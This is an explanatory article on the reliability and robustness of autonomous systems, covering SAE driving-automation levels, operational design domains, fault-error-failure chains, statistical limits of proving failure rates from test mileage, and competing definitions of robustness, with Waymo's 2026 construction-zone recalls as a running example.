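# Robustness and reliability in autonomous systems: novel inputs, graceful degradation and running without continuous monitoring

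## Autonomous systems, their operating limits and the vocabulary of failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, unattended metro trains, implanted defibrillators and software agents that edit code on their own. Engineers judge these systems partly by their reliability and robustness. Reliability is the probability that a system will perform correctly for a given time or distance under stated conditions. Robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers designed for or tested. A very reliable system may still not be very robust, which matters most when nobody is monitoring it.

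A driverless car might pass thousands of ordinary roadworks without trouble, then one night reach a layout it has never encountered, with cones running diagonally across two lanes and a gap between them wide enough for a car. Anyone deciding whether this car may carry passengers on its own would want to know how often it fails, what it does with something new, whether it detects that the thing is new, what it does next, and who, if anyone, is watching. Its good record is evidence of how often it fails at ordinary roadworks, but provides very little evidence about the other questions.

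Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a version of this problem in 2026. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the company's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on the 3,871 affected vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

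In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after more work zone incursions, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in every US market. Days later it issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The same cars had presumably handled many roadworks correctly.

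### Who watches and who takes over

Most autonomous machines work in a loop. Sensors take in data, perception software turns the data into a model of the surroundings, planning software picks an action, and controllers carry it out. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues add in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that the system should run this loop for long periods without human intervention and adapt to changes. But many machines run the loop with a person standing by, so it is useful to distinguish them by what that person still has to do.

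*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for road vehicles, with six levels numbered 0 to 5. Three of them matter here, and they differ in who must watch and who must take over.

At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver watches the road throughout and takes over immediately when something goes wrong. At level 3 the system does all of the driving, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system signals them to, and the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At level 4 the system also does all of the driving, and if it cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without anyone on board having to take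 over.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 is easy to misread because both keep a person in the seat. Level 2 is the highest level that requires the person to monitor continuously, which means watching throughout with the power to intervene at once, a task a device can also perform. A level 3 user has the much lighter duty of being available to respond when alerted. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which someone can respond to without having watched it beforehand.

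At level 4 the passenger has no duties and may have no way to help. ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports the account of Elliot Slade, who was about five minutes into a ride along Highway 101 when the car reached roadworks. He said it went through the cones and then sped up, and police followed.

A level describes what the manufacturer intended. SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests could verify a system's level, and that poor performance does not change it. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still expected to take over. Calling a car "level 4" therefore assigns responsibility for the emergency stop but does not indicate how well the car performs it.

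SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides how much a vehicle may depend on outside help. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) illustrates this problem with a group of robotaxis that were stranded in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the mobile phone network. Outside the standard, however, the looser usage has become the norm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a definition that requires only action "with little or no human supervision", so a system that relies on a phone network can still qualify.

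### The operational design domain

Below level 5, a system is meant to work only within its operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions its makers designed it for, such as places, speeds, weather and tasks. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Another example is a system for slow freeway traffic in fair weather on well-kept roads that are not under construction.

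A restricted operating domain can make automation much easier. Airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers that keep everything else out. Building a level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder technical problem, despite the lower level.

A human operator also enforces a system's operating limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather even if the aircraft would permit flying into it. Koopman and Widen point out that without a person in charge, the system itself has to refuse trips outside its domain and respond safely when conditions suddenly push it out, such as a cloudburst on a day forecast to be sunny. To respond safely, the system has to detect that it has left its domain.

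A system can also encounter situations it cannot handle while still inside its operating domain. A domain is described by a list of conditions, and if that list has ten attributes (road type, lighting, rainfall and so on) with five possible values each, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, combinations, more than any test programme drives. Each condition also covers many different situations. "Freeway with roadworks", for example, includes every possible arrangement of cones. SAE International illustrates remote assistance, in which a distant person advises the system at its request, with a level 4 car that meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot find a way around them.

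Hodge and colleagues draw the situation as nested regions. Everything the system could possibly meet forms one large region, and the operational design domain is a smaller region within it. Inside the domain lies the part that the system's learned model actually covers, and that part has holes of its own. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market:

- A Chinese road sign lies outside the domain, and nobody promised that the detector would read it.
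- A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but so few training images contained it that the model may never have learned it.
- Another European sign appeared in the training data, yet the model failed to learn it, because the developers had tuned the training for the best overall score.

A check on the boundary of the domain would catch only the Chinese sign. The two European signs satisfy every written condition, and the detector can still misread them. Real boundaries are probably also less clear than the one in the diagram. Troubitsyna and colleagues summarise discussions from a 2024 seminar with many engineers from industry, where experts called the lack of specification and consistency in operational design domains a critical issue. If the boundary is vague, knowing that a system is inside its domain provides only weak assurance.

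### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers need to distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure" because each word marks a different place to intervene, though people generally use them more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions and arranges the three as a causal chain.

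A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active only when an input or condition, called its activation pattern, makes it produce an error. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, a car's camera system may miss a cone in one frame and detect it in the next, before the error affects how the car moves.

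Waymo's May incidents are a useful example. According to NHTSA's recall report, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This example assumes that the software's priorities were to blame.

1. The fault is the wrong weighting in the planning software. It sits dormant on an open freeway, where swerving away from a hazard into the next lane is perfectly sensible.
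2. The activation pattern is a hazard ahead together with a coned-off lane beside it.
3. The error is an internal plan that ranks the route between the cones above staying in lane.
4. The failure is the car driving at speed through a closed lane.

The report describes only the causes and the outcome, so the third step is inferred, but some internal state of that kind must have existed.

The chain also repeats at different scales. If the perception software fails to report a construction zone, that component has failed. For the planner, which relies on its output, the same event is an external fault. The planner may then work as its programmers intended and still send the car into the construction zone. This is one reason why testing components separately gives only limited evidence of how the whole car will behave.

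Repairing one link also does not guarantee the rest. The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. The repair may have been incomplete, or a different fault may have produced the same failure in the November incidents.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish *signalled* failures, which the system's own checks detect and warn about, from *unsignalled* failures, which trigger no such warning. This distinction matters a lot for a system that runs unwatched. An attentive driver may notice an unsignalled failure by looking out of the window, but in a car with no driver, the failure continues until something outside the car interrupts it.

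### Failure and harm

Under these definitions, a failure need not hurt anyone. A car that stops for a drifting plastic bag has failed, because its job was to carry the passenger onwards, but usually the only result is a delay. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish reliability, the continuity of correct service, from safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences. Increasing safety can reduce reliability, as when a car stops at the slightest doubt.

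Stopping is not always harmless, however. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen, who cite these figures, note that no incident definitively led to an injury. But some of the cars had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash, which can keep passengers safe and still delay an ambulance.

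Conversely, a system can do what its designers specified and still endanger people. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving automation system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. It broke traffic law and could have struck a pedestrian its sensors had missed, and it was later recalled.

Whether to call that a failure depends on the definition used. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, meaning departures from the design intent, so it can miss a bad design that is faithfully executed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this gap by adding incomplete specifications and technical limitations to the causes of hazards. Avižienis and colleagues had already gone further by judging failure against what the system is for, whatever its written specification says. They call a mismatch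 between the two a specification fault. Their rule seems better for autonomous systems, although they admit that people can dispute whether a failure occurred and sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

A safety record can show no harm even when a system has failed. Waymo said that it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed-lane problem behind its November recall, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That is good news about harm, but it would be badly misleading as a count of failures, because the cars had repeatedly entered lanes where a worker might have been standing.

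### Components that learn from examples

In conventional software, an engineer can read a rule that another engineer wrote and work out what it will do with an untested input. A learned component, usually a neural network, has no such rule. Training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples. The trained component then returns an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any of the examples. Nobody chose those outputs, and there are too many to list. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Engineers can write a requirement such as "detect every road worker", but Troubitsyna and colleagues describe mapping such a requirement to the pixel values the network receives as an open challenge.

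So the fault may be a gap in the training data, which inspecting the code will not reveal. Koopman and Widen imagine a data set with too few people in yellow clothing. The trained network might then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person. Ordinary testing can miss this if the test images come from the same source as the training images, since both will have the same gap. As partial remedies, engineers have formally verified some planning and decision-making components, and they can put a conventional program around a network to restrict what its outputs may cause. Whether developers can find enough of the dangerous situations before release remains in dispute. ISO 21448 is based on the assumption that they can, but Koopman and Widen doubt it because the hazards on public roads may consist largely of many different, extremely rare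 situations.

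## Reliability: failure rates and how much operation it takes to establish them

Engineers can use a record of correctly handled roadworks to estimate how often a car will fail at roadworks in future, but only for a stated pattern of use. This pattern, called the operational profile, is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and situations occur in use. A system's reliability is always a probability relative to one such profile.

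Software has a failure rate even though programs do not wear out and a fault is either in the code or it isn't. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, attribute the randomness to the program's surroundings. Inputs arrive from there at random and the program handles each one correctly or incorrectly, so its errors also occur at random, although the code stays the same.

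Suppose a driverless car mishandles one in every 1,000 sets of roadworks and nothing else. In a city where it meets roadworks every 500 miles on average, it fails twice per million miles. In a city that is laying new tram lines, where it meets them every 50 miles, the same software fails 20 times per million miles because the operating profile is different.

The usual formula follows from the same picture. Let *p* be the chance of failure on each input and *K* the number of inputs per hour. The chance of getting through *t* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*Kt*</sup>, which for very small *p* is almost exactly e<sup>−*Kpt*</sup>. Writing λ for *Kp* gives

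R(t) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

Here R(t) is the probability that the system runs for a time or distance *t* without failing, λ is the failure rate (the average number of failures per hour or per mile), and e is approximately 2.718. The car above has an 82% chance (e<sup>−0.2</sup>) of driving 100,000 miles without a failure in the first city and a 14% chance (e<sup>−2</sup>) in the second.

The formula requires λ to stay constant, which means that a car that has driven 100,000 miles without a failure is exactly as likely to fail in the next mile as it was in its first. This is a reasonable description of unchanged software in unchanged use, but a poor one of a brake pad, which wears with use.

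### What a clean record shows

Nobody knows the failure rate λ in advance, so it has to be estimated from operation. The simplest case is a system that has not failed yet. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is e<sup>−λn</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because a system with any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a failure.

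A hypothetical fleet of 50 cars that each drive 40,000 miles in a year without a crash covers 2 million miles, so the upper limit on its crash rate is 1.5 per million miles, or 150 per 100 million. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, puts human drivers in the US at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The year's driving is therefore decent evidence that the fleet crashes less often than people do.

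The fleet's record provides almost no evidence about deaths. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the 2013 data that Kalra and Paddock used. The fleet's upper limit for deaths is also 150 per 100 million miles, about 138 times the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a given level. If that level is *F* failures per mile, the reliability per mile is *R* = 1 − *F*, and the distance needed for a confidence level *C* is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*). For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, the distance is 275 million miles, and the 3/*n* rule gives the same answer. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

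That is the least demanding version of the test, since it requires no deaths at all and only tries to match human drivers. The other versions take much longer:

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
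| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the 275-million-mile test. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance of having none is only 22%. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

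*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's *Driving to Safety* and two car-industry studies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from the binomial distribution, and its two figures in billions of miles each involve nearly 100 expected deaths, where the normal approximation works well enough.

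A better objection is that a large commercial fleet could feasibly drive these distances. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet of 4,000 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would pass 275 million miles in about 15 months.

However, Kalra and Paddock's claim was about demonstrating safety *before* release, and a fleet that large is already carrying the public. People still cite the 2016 argument in debates about current robotaxis. The security writer Bruce Schneier, for example, quoted its abstract at length in *AI vs. Human Drivers* in December 2025. The argument remains correct about pre-release testing but is a weaker guide to what operating a large fleet can show after release.

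The human benchmark also changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Many crashes and injuries also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly, so their estimates of the required test mileage are too low.

### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

Designers of life-critical aircraft software have aimed for far stricter targets, with failure probabilities of around one in a billion over missions of one to ten hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one machine.

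Butler and Finelli used a stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which implies an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

The benchmark for driving is much less demanding. At 25 mph, the human death rate above is about one per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times as frequent as one per billion hours. This is why a large taxi fleet can hope to collect the evidence eventually, while an aircraft manufacturer cannot.

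Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to model how reliability improves as programmers find and remove bugs, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth bug. Extending that trend to the aircraft target, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. The model may well be right, but finding the last few bugs would still take far too much testing.

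The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions and the versions fail independently, two fail together in about three of every trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is then about one in 100 million, even though nobody tested any version to that level.

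Using several versions of a program to achieve high reliability depends on the versions failing independently, but programmers working separately can make the same mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independent versions would. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

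Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *s* hours, averaged over all the rates that remain plausible, is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving the next thousand is therefore about even. To be confident that the system will run for a billion hours, the observer must either have watched it for roughly that long or have been nearly convinced of its reliability at the start.

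Aircraft software can still be reliable, but the case for its reliability has to rest mostly on something other than hours of operation.

### Adding what engineers already know

Before a car drives on a public road, its makers will have analysed its design, simulated it and perhaps proved that parts of the software behave correctly. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road miles by using it to form a prior belief about the failure rate, then updating that belief as the miles accumulate. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody holds beliefs that detailed. An analyst who fills in the rest with a convenient distribution can easily make the result too optimistic without noticing.

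Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini and others, deals with this by requiring much less from the assessor. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a new variant to driverless cars. The assessor gives only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some low value. The calculation then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

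A simple version works by hand. Let *p* be the failure rate to beat, ε a lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ their prior confidence that the true rate is ε or less. The least favourable prior places all of θ at exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After *n* failure-free miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

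θe<sup>−εn</sup> / (θe<sup>−εn</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−pn</sup>)

Let *p* be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. An assessor who starts at θ = 0.9 needs 76 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence. The distance rises to 159 million miles at θ = 0.8 and 300 million at θ = 0.5, which is more than the 275 million needed with no prior. At θ = 0.95 the required distance is zero because the assessor is already 95% confident before testing.

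So the reduction in testing comes from the prior, which has to be justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) similarly concludes that prior knowledge brings substantial advantages if the design supports strong expectations of safety before road testing. Being 90% confident that a car's death rate is one-tenth of the human rate is a very strong expectation when its perception depends on a large neural network.

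Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer one way to supply such evidence for a learned classifier. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label. For each cell they estimate two numbers: the probability that an input in actual use falls there (Op<sub>i</sub>), and the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong (λ<sub>i</sub>), which they find by testing many slight variations. The overall chance of misclassifying the next input is the weighted sum

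λ = Σ Op<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>i</sub>

They demonstrated this with a classifier that sorted points scattered over a square into two classes. With 62,500 cells, the estimated chance of misclassification was 0.0049, compared with an error rate of 0.018 on the ordinary test set. A plain average over the cells gave 0.0030. The weighted estimate was higher because the classifier made its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs landed unusually often.

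The result has a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899, barely above the estimate, but that precision depends on some generous assumptions. The data must reflect actual use, but developers often balance training data so that rare classes are well represented. Cells with no data are a bigger problem because they contain no labelled examples. Dong and colleagues treat the classifier's majority answer in those cells as correct, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If it gives every input in an empty cell the same wrong label, the method records no errors there.

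For photographs, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method compresses the images to a few dimensions and tests only a sample of cells.

Engineers can also learn more from each test by choosing its conditions well. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026) describes a method that first searches for the conditions in which a system is likely to fail, then tests those conditions much more often than they occur in use. The method weights each result to correct for the oversampling. If hard braking by the car ahead makes up one in 10,000 real encounters but half of the tests, each hard-braking failure counts as 0.0002 of a failure.

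In DNV's trials on a simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, this gave tighter upper limits than random testing with the same budget. The limits still depend on a realistic simulator and correct assumptions about operating conditions. An event missing from both would not be tested or counted in the limits.

### What can invalidate a failure rate

All of these numbers apply to future operation only if the operational profile and the software stay the same. Failures must also be independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

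Software updates routinely break the second condition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that engineers must then retest whatever the change affects. Applied strictly, this rule restarts the mileage count at every release. The 4,000-taxi fleet above drives about 18 million miles a month. If it is updated monthly, a month without a death supports an upper limit no lower than 16 deaths per 100 million miles, about 15 times the human rate. Waymo's June update was also such a change, although it was intended as a repair.

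A new city changes the profile. The car that fails twice per million miles in one city and 20 times per million in another could, with a little luck, complete a million miles in the first without a failure. Its operator could then quote an upper limit of three failures per million miles. In the second city the true rate is nearly seven times that limit, even though the calculation was correct and the software is unchanged.

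Failures caused by city-wide events are not independent across cars. The overloaded phone network in San Francisco reportedly stopped several robotaxis at once. Suppose 1,000 cars operate in one city for a year without such an event. This provides 1,000 car-years of evidence about failures that strike each car separately, but only one city-year of evidence about network outages, for which the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of three a year. Adding another thousand cars in the same city would not lower that limit.

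Dependence also appears in real records. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, that four companies reported from tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events were independent and the model otherwise correct, the ratio of the variation in monthly counts to their average would be near 1. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

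The extra variation widens the error bars. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after the correction the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero. The extra variation might come from clustering, changes of route or a changing mix of cars, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. Disengagements are also a poor substitute for crashes, since they miss any dangerous behaviour that the safety driver did not interrupt.

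### Staged release and evidence from earlier versions

Developers can reasonably reply that they rarely replace the whole system or move to a completely unfamiliar place, so discarding all the earlier mileage data seems wasteful. They can also expand in steps, using each stage completed without failures as evidence for a slightly larger one.

The *t*/(*t* + *s*) formula shows why it helps to expand operation in small steps. After a million clean miles, an observer with no strong prior should give a 91% chance to another 100,000 clean miles, but only a 9% chance to another 10 million. A company therefore needs much less evidence to release a few cars than to launch nationally. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Strigini and co-authors, 2022) analyzes this approach mathematically and finds it sound in the right circumstances, with the result again depending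 heavily on prior confidence in the system.

Reusing evidence after a change requires an argument that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a car entering a new operating domain. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 9% of the new domain, compared with 14% of the old one, which supports a confidence of 0.9 that the car will do no worse there. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence that the car meets its target from 0.844 to about 0.899. About 120 more scenarios in the new domain would have the same effect.

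An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is useful, but it comes from an example of a move to an *easier* domain. A move from dry, wide streets to a snowy city would presumably earn less credit, because it would be harder to defend the claim that the car will do no worse. The credit also depends on the kind of update, since a small correction to one component may leave most of the earlier evidence valid, while retraining the perception network could change the car's behaviour almost anywhere.

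Staging can limit the damage from a city-wide event by exposing only a small number of cars, but it provides little evidence about how often such events occur unless the stages cover many cities or many years.

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the test method, so they recommended regulation that anticipates it, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change as results come in. They also proposed that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during the pilots, because the public would be helping to collect the evidence.

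## Robustness, and how it differs from reliability on rare cases

A failure rate describes one operational profile, so it is a poor guide to what the same car would do in a blizzard, with mud on a camera, or at a traffic cone layout that no engineer anticipated. Robustness in its broadest sense covers all three cases. Engineers and lawmakers often use the word more narrowly, and some of their narrower meanings exclude the unanticipated cone layout.

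### Five definitions

The most widely copied definition of robustness, from the 1990 software glossary IEEE 610.12, is the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". An invalid input is one the system should never receive, such as a negative distance. An overloaded network would be a stressful condition. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, takes the same wording from a 2010 international vocabulary, and Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) adopted it for their review of research on software robustness.

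This works well for conventional software. But cones running diagonally across two lanes make a valid camera image, and a clear, quiet night is not a stressful condition, so a car could drive straight through the cones and still count as robust.

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are too frequent or too severe, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. An external fault starts outside the system, such as a wrong map from a supplier or a false message from a hacker. The cones are hard to classify here too, because laying them diagonally is unusual but isn't a fault. The fault is the dormant one in the car's own software, so the failure counts against the car's dependability in general but not its robustness.

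The US standards institute NIST defines robustness more broadly in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, describes robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody initially anticipated. Under this definition, a system should also minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A car that stops safely in front of the cones would meet that second requirement even though it fails to take its passenger any further.

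The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness most broadly, as performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. A draft standard on testing neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes it usable by dividing robustness into two kinds. *In-domain* robustness concerns noise, outliers and rare events inside the intended domain. *Out-of-distribution* robustness concerns inputs from outside the domain, or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, a bad microphone or a rare loanword tests in-domain robustness, and an Austrian speaker tests out-of-distribution robustness.

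In the EU, robustness will be a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It does not define robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the requirement covers unintentional causes, including shifts in the data a system receives, while a separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers attacks. On this reading, mud that alters a camera image is a robustness problem, but the same pattern sprayed onto the road sign by a vandal is a cybersecurity problem. Machine-learning researchers use the term more broadly, to cover both cases.

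| Definition | A fault | A small change to an input | A shift in conditions | Something wholly new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 610.12 | If it produces an invalid input | If it makes the input invalid | If the new conditions are stressful | Only if invalid or stressful |
| Avižienis and colleagues | If it is external | If an external fault or attack causes it | Only if it amounts to an external fault | Only if it amounts to an external fault |
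| NIST | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes, including unforeseen uses |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 15 | Yes, inside or outside | Yes, if unintentional | Yes, as Nolte and colleagues read it | Not named |

The last column matters most for a machine that nobody is watching, because someone monitoring it would usually handle the situations its designers didn't anticipate. The NIST and ISO/IEC definitions are therefore better for autonomous systems, although they are much harder to test against.

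European manufacturers don't yet know what the law will require in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Technical standards are supposed to make the article's "appropriate level" of robustness measurable. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

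### Averages and worst cases

Let *x* be a situation, P(x) the probability of meeting it in normal use, and s(x) a score of 1 if the system handles it acceptably and 0 if it doesn't. Reliability per situation is the average score over the profile:

A(P) = Σ P(x)s(x)

A changed condition *c*, such as snow, has its own profile Q<sub>c</sub>, which gives a lot of weight to situations that P makes rare or leaves out. The average score under that condition is A(Q<sub>c</sub>). Given a set C of such conditions, testers can report robustness in two ways:

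- as a worst case, min A(Q<sub>c</sub>) over all the conditions in C
- as a ratio to normal performance, A(Q<sub>c</sub>)/A(P)

Reliability therefore needs one profile, and its answer changes if the weights change. Robustness needs a list of conditions and no weights at all.

Consider two imaginary delivery robots that cross roads on their own. The table gives the share of crossings that each one completes safely.

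| | Normal conditions | Snow | Smeared camera | Worst case | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 99.99% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Robot B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 0.98 |

Robot A is reliable but fragile, whereas Robot B performs steadily at a mediocre level. Leaving cameras aside, A has the lower average failure rate over a year as long as snow affects fewer than about 2.5% of crossings, or roughly nine days. In a city with three snowy days a year, A fails at 0.34% of its crossings and B at 1.01%.

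The average doesn't show what happens on those three days. Suppose each type has a fleet of 1,000 robots that makes 50,000 crossings a day. Fleet A has about five failures on an ordinary day and 20,000 on a snowy one, while fleet B has 500 on an ordinary day and 1,000 on a snowy one. A city might reasonably prefer A and keep it indoors when it snows, provided a person or the robot itself notices the snow in time. If neither would, B looks much better, though 500 failed crossings a day is still not a good record.

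Both measures can mislead. A robot that completes half of its crossings in every kind of weather has a perfect ratio of 1. The worst case depends on which conditions the testers include. If they allow every possible input, it is close to useless, because some input will defeat almost any neural network. Nolte and colleagues note that altering pixels in ways a person may not see can significantly change a network's output. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without its list of conditions, just as a failure rate is hard to interpret without its profile.

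### Rare and novel inputs

People in the driverless car industry tend to call any awkward situation an "edge case", which blurs the useful distinction between rare and novel inputs. A rare input is of a known kind that seldom occurs, while a novel input is of a kind absent from the system's design, training and testing. Whether an input is novel therefore depends on the history of the particular system, while its rarity depends on how often that kind of input occurs in the world.

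An input can be common in the world but novel to a system that never encountered it in training. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of high-visibility vests, which are common on roads but missing from the data of a developer whose training drives avoided construction zones. Conversely, heavy parkas are rare in summer but would not be novel to a car trained through a winter.

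Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also separates several ways an input can be new. It can lie between the conditions a car was trained on. For example, a car trained on dry and wet roads may meet a damp one and arbitrarily treat it as either. It can also lie far outside those conditions, as a frozen road would. Or every element can be familiar and only the combination new. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop and then go once the person has crossed or moved away. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign around.

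The combinations are probably the largest group, since their number multiplies with every element added. They are also the hardest to list in advance, because no single element looks strange.

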